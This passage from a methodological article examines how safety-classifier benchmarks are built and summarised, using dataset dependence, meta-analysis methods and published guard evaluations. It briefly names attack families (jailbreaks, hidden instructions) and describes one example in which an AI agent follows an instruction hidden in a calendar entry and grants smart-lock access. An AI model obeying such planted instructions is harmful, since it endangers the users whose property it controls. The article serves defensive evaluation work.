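|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, even a thousand jailbreak datasets provide less information than two unrelated datasets, so a tester would learn more by adding one dataset of another kind than by adding more jailbreak datasets.

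Prompts within a dataset can resemble each other too. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) converted prompts to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and found clusters in every benchmark they examined, including HarmBench. They also ran two small language models on four sets of attacks and estimated how many clusters each set contained. Treating every prompt as independent overestimated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, the true standard error would be about 2.4 times the usual one, and some of the neural network's smaller significant gains would no longer be significant.

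The correction gives each cluster equal weight, which can change a comparison. On one set of attacks, the success rates for the two models were 31% and 21% before the correction and 26% and 24% after it. The first model's interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%, even though the correction implies that the data contain less independent information. This happened because the correction treats the clusters as fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from new kinds of prompt.

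### Three methods from meta-analysis

Meta-analysts have the same difficulty when one study reports several results. They can average that study's results first, fit a model with an extra level, or keep the original average and correct its standard error.

**Averaging first** means that the tester averages the differences within each family of datasets and then averages the family results. This follows from the usual procedure described by Deeks and colleagues, in which reviewers calculate one summary for each study and then combine the summaries in a weighted average. The method is easy to explain and stops a large family from dominating, but it counts a family with one dataset as much as a family with five, even though the average from one dataset is less reliable.

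**A three-level model** estimates how much results vary within families and between them. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, used one to combine 195 accuracies from 20 studies of classifiers that label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, for example. Each study supplied between 2 and 39 results. In the notation for per-task differences, with dataset i in family j, the equations are:

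| Equation | What varies in the tweet studies | What varies for safety classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| d_ij = θ_ij + e_ij | the tweets in a test set | the items in a dataset |
| θ_ij = κ_j + w_ij | the results within a study | the datasets within a family |
| κ_j = μ + b_j | the studies | the families |

Here θ_ij is the true difference on one dataset, κ_j is the average for its family, and μ is the average over all families. The two-level random-effects model combines w_ij and b_j into a single deviation. Keeping them apart gives an estimate of the correlation:

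ρ = variance of b_j / (variance of b_j + variance of w_ij)

Rohde and colleagues found that about 71% of the variation in accuracy was between studies and 29% within them, so ρ was about 0.71. By the design effect, the study with 39 results provided only as much information as about 1.4 unrelated results. Features of the studies, such as the number of sentiment classes, explained about a third of the variation between studies, which suggests that much of the resemblance among results from the same study came from causes nobody had recorded.

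The model's weights depend on ρ. If ρ is close to 1, families get nearly equal weight, as in averaging first. If ρ is zero, every dataset gets equal weight, as in the macro average (assuming sampling noise is negligible).

**Cluster-robust standard errors** do not change the macro average. To compute them, the analyst subtracts the average from each difference, sums the remainders within each family, squares each sum and adds the squares. Dividing by the square of the number of datasets gives the variance of the average. Remainders with the same sign within a family add up and increase the standard error, while those with opposite signs cancel. The method doesn't need a model of the correlation, but it needs a fair number of families. With only a few, the standard errors tend to be too small, even after the usual correction.

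### The running comparison in six groups

Fomin's list of datasets divides the 17 into six groups. The table gives the neural network's differences from the logistic regression, in percentage points.

| Group | Differences on individual datasets | Average |
|---|---|---:|
| Harmful requests | advbench +6.3, HarmBench +2.0 | +4.2 |
| Jailbreaks | wildjailbreak +1.0, yanismiraoui −10.2 | −4.6 |
| Hidden instructions | BIPIA −3.0, injecagent +1.1, llmail −25.6 | −9.2 |
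| Password extraction | mosscap +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Mixed | jayavibhav +6.5, qualifire 0.0, safeguard +0.7, deepset +0.7 | +2.0 |
| Harmless prompts | enron −1.5, openorca +0.9, dolly_15k +0.2, 10k_prompts 0.0, softAge +1.3 | +0.2 |

The six averages have a mean of −0.4, and four of them are positive. The 95% interval for the mean runs from −6.2 to +5.3, about 1.5 times as wide as the interval calculated by treating the 17 datasets as independent. The spread is much more uncertain when estimated from six averages than from 17 differences.

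The macro average was −0.9, so grouping halves the apparent loss, mainly because Mosscap counts for more. It is alone in its group, so its weight rises from 6% to 17%, while the combined weight of the five harmless datasets falls from 29% to 17%. llmail contributes little to the change because its weight only falls from 1/17 to 1/18.

The count now provides almost no evidence for the neural network. The sign test's p-value rises from 0.12 for 11 wins and 4 losses to 0.69 for 4 wins and 2 losses. Even five wins out of six would have given 0.22. One of the four wins is the average gain of 0.2 points on harmless prompts, a difference few operators would care about.

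The mean still slightly favours the logistic regression, and the count favours the neural network. The worst case, however, looks much milder than it should. The largest loss for any family is 9.2 points, on hidden instructions, but this is an average that includes a 25.6-point loss on llmail. The worst case is therefore better calculated from individual datasets, even when the mean and the count use families.

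The other two methods give similar results:

| Method | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 independent datasets | −0.9 | 1.8 | −4.7 to +2.9 |
| Cluster-robust errors | −0.9 | 2.0 | −6.0 to +4.3 |
| Three-level model | −0.9 | 2.1 | −6.3 to +4.6 |
| Averages within groups first | −0.4 | 2.2 | −6.2 to +5.3 |

For the three-level model, a simple analysis of variance gives a variance of about 9 between groups and 47 within them. This makes ρ about 0.16, so the 17 datasets count as about 12 unrelated ones. The low value fits Fomin's finding that accuracy varies more within attack categories than between them. But six groups are too few to estimate ρ well. Its 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 0.8, and at the top of that range the 17 datasets would count as only about six unrelated ones.

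A single ρ also describes these groups poorly. The differences on the five harmless datasets are all within 3 points of one another, while those on the hidden-instruction datasets are up to 27 points apart. An operator would learn very little from a sixth harmless dataset but could learn a lot from a fourth hidden-instruction dataset.

### Where one family ends and another begins

These results depend on how the datasets are grouped, and *When Benchmarks Lie* itself groups them in more than one way. One of its results tables separates attacks on AI agents from other hidden instructions, which would put injecagent in a group of its own. One could also reasonably move jayavibhav and qualifire from the mixed group to the jailbreak group, since both contain many jailbreaks.

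| Grouping | Groups improved | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original six groups | 4 of 6 | −0.4 | −6.2 to +5.3 |
| Injecagent separate | 5 of 7 | −0.9 | −7.1 to +5.2 |
| Jayavibhav and qualifire with jailbreaks | 4 of 6 | 0.0 | −5.3 to +5.3 |

Zero is well inside all three intervals, so how we count or weight similar datasets doesn't matter much here. If the intervals were narrower, that choice could determine which classifier appeared to generalize better.

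Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tried to fix inconsistent categories by relabelling the data. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 conversations from nine public safety datasets. They merged the datasets' overlapping categories into 15, such as hate speech, self-harm and cyberattacks. Three language models from different companies then labelled every conversation. Mo and colleagues accepted a label when all three models agreed on whether the conversation was unsafe and on its categories. Human annotators decided the other 12,327 cases.

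Some of the original datasets had only "safe" or "unsafe" labels, which didn't show the kinds of harm they covered. Relabelling individual conversations by kind of harm lets a tester compare similar data and divide a mixed dataset among several families instead of putting all of it in one.

The shared labels do not make the sources interchangeable, though. Mo and colleagues trained guards on seven of the nine sources and tested them on the other two, using the same 15 categories. Llama Guard 3's F1 for unsafe conversations was 90.5 on unseen conversations from the seven training sources and 66.1 on the other two sources. Qwen3Guard-8B's fell from 91.3 to 36.9. A different mix of safe and unsafe conversations may explain part of these drops, since F1 depends on it, but the sources clearly still differ after relabelling, and reporting results only by category would hide those differences.

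Relabelling may even introduce a new kind of dependence. The nine datasets originally came from different teams, which presumably made somewhat different labelling mistakes. In GuardZoo, a mistake that all three language models make can affect every source. Humans did not adjudicate the 62% of labels on which the models agreed, so they could not catch such mistakes.

The categories also overlap, with about 35% of the unsafe conversations belonging to two or more. In one example, an AI agent follows a hidden instruction in a calendar entry and gives someone permanent access to a smart lock. GuardZoo labels this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. Fomin, who groups datasets by method of attack, would presumably file it under hidden instructions. Either scheme can be appropriate, depending on whether the claim is about new kinds of harm or new kinds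 of attack.

Mo and colleagues then combine the categories into five domains and train a specialised guard for each. The table compares these guards with a single guard trained on everything, using the largest version of each. Each score is the average F1 across the categories in a domain.

| Domain | Categories | Specialised guards | Single guard | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent safety | 1 | 93.6 | 83.1 | +10.5 |
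| Cybersecurity | 3 | 83.7 | 81.4 | +2.3 |
| Social risks | 4 | 71.8 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 1 | 83.3 | 82.8 | +0.5 |
| Physical harm | 5 | 80.3 | 78.3 | +2.0 |

Specialisation adds 2.6 points on average if each domain counts equally, but only 1.3 if each category does. Half of the apparent benefit therefore depends on treating agent safety, a single category, as a whole domain. Some of the other boundaries are also debatable. Copyright violations are classed under cybersecurity, and the published list of domains leaves out terrorism and organised crime. Mo and colleagues do not claim that their division is the best possible.

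### Deciding on the groups in advance

Medical reviewers face similar choices, such as whether to combine all types of exercise in a review of arthritis treatments. In the Cochrane handbook chapter *Defining the criteria for including studies*, McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) tell reviewers to plan the groups in their protocol, before they know which studies they will include. Reviewers may change the plan later if they explain why, but not because of the results.

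Several of the chapter's other rules would carry over well to safety benchmarks:

- Use an established classification if a suitable one exists, preferably one that experts and users developed together.
- Plan both narrow and broad groups, in case some of the narrow ones turn out to contain too few studies.
- Separate treatments when the difference between them would affect a decision about whether or how to use them.
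- Decide beforehand what to do with combined treatments. One review of therapies for panic disorder counted education combined with cognitive behavioural therapy as cognitive behavioural therapy.

The last rule would help with mixed datasets. A tester could assign jayavibhav to its most common kind of attack, or keep a separate mixed group as Fomin does. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a group for combined treatments may contain a lot of unexplained variation, and the same is likely true of a group of mixed datasets.

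The requirement to plan before knowing the studies is harder to meet, because most researchers who build a safety benchmark already know the public datasets and roughly how existing guards perform on them. They can still publish their groupings of the datasets before testing a new classifier. If several groupings are defensible, they can report the result under each, which is the kind of sensitivity analysis Deeks and colleagues recommend for influential decisions.

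### Resampling whole clusters on leaderboards

*SOTA or Luck?* shows how much clustering can matter on leaderboards for language models. It estimates how far luck inflates the top score, since the model in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good. One of its main examples is SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 systems on 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. Problems from the same repository may favour the same systems, so the paper repeats its analysis with each repository's problems kept together:

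1. For each repository, add up how far a system's results lie above or below its overall score.
2. Multiply the totals for that repository by a random number, using the same number for every system.
3. Divide by the total number of problems, add the results to the systems' overall scores, and rank the systems again.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times with new random numbers.

The estimated inflation of the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 1.12 points when individual problems were resampled, and 1.16 points with a wild-cluster bootstrap, which keeps problems from the same repository together. The leading tier, meaning the systems that could not be clearly separated from the leader, shrank from 13 systems to 4.

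Surprisingly, allowing for dependence makes the ranking look more certain. This may be partly because the paper's resampling of individual problems draws only 268 of them each time, which makes the rankings noisier, while the cluster version keeps the noise at the level expected for all 500. The smaller leading tier is therefore not good evidence that clustering makes the ranking more reliable.

Tau2 Telecom is a set of 114 customer-service tasks. Clustering these tasks by their three types of problem raised the estimated inflation from 0.18 to 1.05 points and lowered the leader's chance of ranking first from 94.3% to 75.5%, even though the clustered version should have had less noise. *SOTA or Luck?* treats this as a stress test, because the paper's mathematical guarantees assume independent tasks and three clusters are too few for a reliable estimate. A safety benchmark with six task families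 would have much the same problem, however many prompts it contained.

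## What published evaluations report, and how the choice of tasks and summary can bias them

Evaluators of safety classifiers choose the test sets, how to group them and how to summarise the results. Each choice can change which classifier ranks first, and evaluators often include their own classifier in the comparison. Seven evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show how far readers can check these choices and their effects.

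In four of them, developers test their own guards. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers the two guards that read a written policy. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces a family of guards from Alibaba. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a fast guard that learns from a slower "teacher" that writes out its reasoning. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them.

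IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes how the company's Granite Guardian models ranked on *GuardBench*, which Bassani and Sanchez (2024) developed at the European Commission. The last two evaluations compare guards from many companies. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. Artificial Analysis produced *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards compared.

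| Evaluation | Test sets | What counts as held out | Headline | Score for each test set | False alarms | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3, one of them internal | not stated | three separate scores | yes | no | none, but one remark on significance |
| Qwen Team | 14 English, 9 Chinese or multilingual | not stated | average F1; first on 8 of 14 | yes | precision for four sets | none in main tables |
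| IBM Research | 40 | languages other than English | average score; six of the top ten places | no | no | none |
| Artificial Analysis | 3 | not stated | average F1 | yes, in charts | yes | none mentioned |
| Harsh and colleagues | 4 | nothing; all guards ready-made | pooled recall | yes | yes | none |
| Islam and colleagues | 5, three of them main | the datasets a version did not train on | better than the teacher in 4 of 6 cases | yes | yes, in the appendix | standard deviation over three training runs |
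| Zheng and colleagues | 5, plus 3 live tests | six kinds of risk, in one experiment | average accuracy | yes | as an average | none in main tables |

None of the main results includes a measure of spread across test sets, such as τ, though readers can calculate it from most of the tables. Readers also usually have to find the weakest test set themselves, although Harsh and colleagues point out one poor result for their top-ranked guard.

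Most of these evaluations test finished guards, which may have trained on the benchmark data. An IBM researcher was pleased with the results on benchmarks "we hadn't tested them on", which leaves open whether the guards had trained on any of them. IBM trained its guards only on English data, so the other languages test transfer. The ranking averages six F1 scores: English prompts, English responses, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. The four non-English scores have a large effect on it. MD-Judge, from another developer, comes eleventh on that average but would be fifth on the two English scores alone, so an operator whose users all write in English could easily overlook it.

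### What the headline averages and counts leave out

Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, unsafe or controversial. Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Qwen Team states that the headline average uses whichever mode scored higher on each test set.

| Guard | Average F1 on seven sets of English prompts |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each set | 90.0 |
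| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the best rival | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always loose | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always strict | 86.2 |

Choosing the mode separately for each test set turns a deficit of less than one point into a lead of three points. Qwen Team made that choice using the test results, and the rival models had only one setting each. Offering two modes is still reasonable, because datasets differ in how strictly they label content, and an operator could pick a mode using a few hundred labelled examples.

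The number of wins depends much less on the mode. Qwen Team reports first place on 8 of 14 English test sets, and the largest model in strict mode still beats every rival on 7. In strict mode, it also still leads in classifying English responses, with an average of 83.6 against 79.9 for the best rival.

The number of tasks improved makes LR-Guard look better than its average gain does. Islam and colleagues trained one version on each of three datasets and tested it on the other two, which gives six comparisons with the teacher. LR-Guard scored 0.4 to 1.3 points higher than the teacher in four of them and 1.3 and 1.4 points lower in the other two, so the average difference is −0.02. Two of the four gains are smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. It would be fairer to say LR-Guard matches its teacher, which is still a good result because it is 19 times as fast on single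 prompts.

A classifier can have a respectable F1 and still flag many safe prompts. The version of LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix has an F1 of 82.4 on another dataset, AEGIS2.0, but according to the appendix it flags 40% of the safe prompts there, compared with 6% on WildGuardMix.

StepGuard has the highest average accuracy of the eight guards that Zheng and colleagues compare. But it comes fifth on one of the five test sets, TS-Bench-Harm, where it scores 73.8% and Llama Guard 3 scores 82.2%. The average is probably a better guide here than that single result, because Llama Guard 3 scores below 50% on all three sets of complete agent transcripts, while StepGuard scores between 71% and 89% on them.

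### Two guards on four datasets

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 guards by recall on 43,393 unsafe prompts pooled from four datasets. Qwen Guard, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, comes first, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety comes second. The table shows their recall on each dataset.

| Dataset | Unsafe prompts | Qwen Guard (%) | Nemotron (%) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
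| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 80.1 | 73.0 | +7.1 |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 94.8 | 88.3 | +6.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 54.5 | 100.0 | −45.5 |
| HarmBench | 103 | 100.0 | 99.0 | +1.0 |

The order of the two guards depends on the summary:

| Summary of recall | Qwen Guard | Nemotron | Ahead |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Pooled | 84.0 | 77.3 | Qwen Guard |
| Datasets won | 3 | 1 | Qwen Guard |
| Macro average | 82.4 | 90.1 | Nemotron |
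| Lowest score | 54.5 | 73.0 | Nemotron |

Qwen Guard leads on pooled recall because RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails contain more than 99% of the unsafe prompts. The 70 StrongREJECT prompts it missed hardly affect its pooled recall, but they lower its macro average by 11 points. It wins on HarmBench by a single prompt.

Harsh and colleagues concluded that their ranking does not depend on the source of the prompts. However, they compared RealToxicityPrompts with the other three datasets combined, and BeaverTails makes up 98% of that group. On StrongREJECT alone, Qwen Guard ranks eleventh of the 14.

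Recall alone does not show which guard is better, because it does not count false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that Qwen Guard flags 46% of the safe prompts and Nemotron 31%. (A chart in the same paper implies 39% for Nemotron.) All the safe prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they affect the ranking. Nemotron ranks first among all 14 guards on four of the paper's six metrics: F1, accuracy, AUROC and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for true and false positives and negatives. Harsh and colleagues rank by recall because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm.

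Two smaller decisions also affect how the guards rank. Harsh and colleagues count Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. They calculate that counting it as safe would have moved Qwen Guard from first to tenth on recall. They also label RealToxicityPrompts with an automatic toxicity score, using 0.5 as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Qwen Guard has the highest recall at every boundary they tried, but on F1 it leads Nemotron at 0.3 and 0.4 and trails it at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

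### Choosing the summary after seeing the results

Nothing in these evaluations shows that anyone picked a summary because it favoured their guard. A small calculation shows how much they could gain by doing so. Suppose that a new classifier is exactly as good as its baseline and that its developers test both on three unrelated datasets. Each difference is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The developers can report any of three summaries:

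- the average difference;
- the number of datasets won;
- the worst case, which favours the new classifier if its largest loss is smaller than its largest gain.

When the three differences are ranked by size, ignoring their signs, eight patterns of gains and losses are equally likely. The new classifier looks worse on every summary only if the largest difference is a loss and at least one of the others is too, which happens in three of the eight patterns. The average is then also negative, because the largest loss outweighs the only possible gain. In the other five patterns the new classifier looks better on at least one summary, so its developers can report a success 62.5% of the time. If they had committed to one summary, the figure would be 50%.

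The three summaries disagree in a quarter of cases, so the developers of each classifier can cite one that favours theirs. With five datasets, the chance that at least one summary favours the new classifier is about 66%. Choosing between two metrics, such as recall and F1, raises that chance further. With three datasets, it would reach 86% if the two metrics gave unrelated results, but it is somewhat lower in practice because they usually agree.

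### Choosing the test sets

Leaving out test sets can bias the reported results more than changing the summary can. Suppose the same developers test on five datasets and publish the best three results. Every published result will be a gain if at least three of the five differences are gains, which happens half the time. If they had chosen three datasets in advance, all three would show gains one time in eight.

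Dropping a single dataset can change which model has the higher average. On Fomin's datasets, the neural network averages 0.9 points below the logistic regression, but 0.7 points above it when llmail is excluded. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) cites research on this "benchmark lottery", in which modest changes to the set of tasks produce different winners.

A paper can also report a result but leave it out of its headline figures. The abstract of *StepGuard* reports that the guard reduces successful attacks on agents by 77% in two live test environments, while the agents' success at legitimate tasks falls by 2.8 points. Zheng and colleagues report a third environment, AgentHarm, separately, which is understandable because it measures attacks differently. There, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%.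 Including AgentHarm would raise the average fall in legitimate-task success from 2.8 points to 7.9. Zheng and colleagues do say in their conclusion that AgentHarm shows a less favourable trade-off.

Leaving out a test set can mislead readers, even unintentionally. Qwen Team reports an F1 of 100 on HarmBench prompts for the four-billion-parameter model in strict mode, but did not include StrongREJECT among its test sets. A reader would not expect from that score that the same model misses 45% of StrongREJECT prompts. The larger version also did unexpectedly poorly on new prompts that Young wrote.

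### Protocols and full results

Medical reviewers could also pick the studies and summaries that suit them, and Cochrane has rules to discourage this. *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) asks reviewers to publish a protocol, a public record of their question and methods, before they fully know the studies' results. The finished review has to explain every departure from the protocol and list the studies that readers might have expected to find, with a reason for excluding each one.

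A protocol for testing a safety classifier could fit on a page. It would name the following:

- the test sets, their versions and the task families they belong to;
- the baselines, and the threshold or mode for every classifier;
- the main summary, and the smallest difference that matters;
- the grounds for rejecting a faulty dataset.

Writing this protocol down takes little time, but it restricts the developers. If they discover after testing that a dataset has bad labels, and the protocol did not allow for it, they should give the results with and without that dataset. A company that is reluctant to reveal its plans for an unreleased product could publish a cryptographic hash of the protocol, a short code that lets it prove later that the document existed and has not changed.

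The bigger difficulty is that developers usually know the public test sets well before the final evaluation. They may have tested designs on them dozens of times and kept the one that scored best. A protocol written after that cannot undo the selection. Unpublished test sets from a third party would solve this, but they are expensive to produce and work only while they stay unpublished. Protocols are far from universal in medicine too. Cumpston and colleagues cite a survey of 300 systematic reviews in which fewer than half gave any information about a protocol or registration.

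Printing all the results takes much less work and adds a page to an appendix. If developers gave the number of right and wrong answers on safe and unsafe texts in every test set, readers could calculate any average, count, worst case or spread themselves. Outsiders still could not check scores on private test sets. For example, OpenAI reports that on its internal test set, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model applied several policies at once correctly for 46.3% of texts, against 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking.

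### Forest plots and missing results

A forest plot is the standard way to display the results of a meta-analysis. Each study has its own row, with a square at the estimated effect and a horizontal line for the 95% confidence interval. A vertical line marks zero, and a diamond at the bottom usually shows the average. Here is a simple one for the difference in recall between Qwen Guard and Nemotron, in percentage points, assuming as before that the two guards' errors are independent:

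```
                     -40       -20        0   +10
RealToxicity                              |   ■    +7.1 (+6.4 to +7.7)
BeaverTails                               |  ■     +6.5 (+5.8 to +7.2)
HarmBench                                 |■       +1.0 (-0.9 to +2.9)
StrongREJECT   ----■----                  |       -45.5 (-53.3 to -37.6)
```

The first two intervals are too narrow to draw at this scale. The plot shows Qwen Guard slightly ahead on three datasets and far behind on the fourth. It has no diamond for the average because the average would be almost meaningless. If we treat the four datasets as a sample from a wider population, the average's 95% interval runs from −48 to +33.

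Reviewers also look for signs of unpublished results. One method is a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its precision. The results of small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the average. If small studies with unfavourable results seem to be missing, someone may have suppressed them. The method would rarely work for safety classifiers, because most evaluations have too few test sets for a gap to stand out. Small safety datasets are also often handwritten and unusually hard, which could make the plot lopsided even if no results were suppressed.

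A more useful check is to compare the test sets in a paper with those in earlier papers, or with a large public collection such as the 40 datasets in GuardBench, and to ask the developers about obvious gaps. If the guard is free to download, anyone with the necessary hardware can run the missing tests, whereas medical reviewers cannot repeat a trial whose results were never published.

### The case for a single headline number

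An operator has to choose one guard, and a table with 20 scores for each candidate doesn't determine which is best. It also lets each developer quote the scores they like best. A single number, calculated the same way for every guard, reduces both problems.

Artificial Analysis uses average F1 over three datasets as its main score, weighting them equally so that ToxicChat, which has 70% of the prompts, does not dominate. It also reports recall and the share of safe content that each guard allows, and concludes that there is "no single best guardrail" because how harmful a miss or a false alarm is depends on the product.

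A single number prevents selective reporting only if the developers choose it before they see the results, and none of the seven evaluations mentions a plan published in advance. A single number also doesn't show whether a guard misses attacks or blocks legitimate users. Cumpston and colleagues recommend that the important outcomes of a review normally include at least one possible benefit and one possible harm. For a guard, the obvious choices are recall and the false positive rate.

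Even a short abstract can include more than one number. For the comparison above, it could report that Qwen Guard's recall averaged 7.7 points lower than Nemotron's across four datasets, with differences from −45.5 to +7.1 points, and that its false positive rate on safe prompts was 15 points higher.
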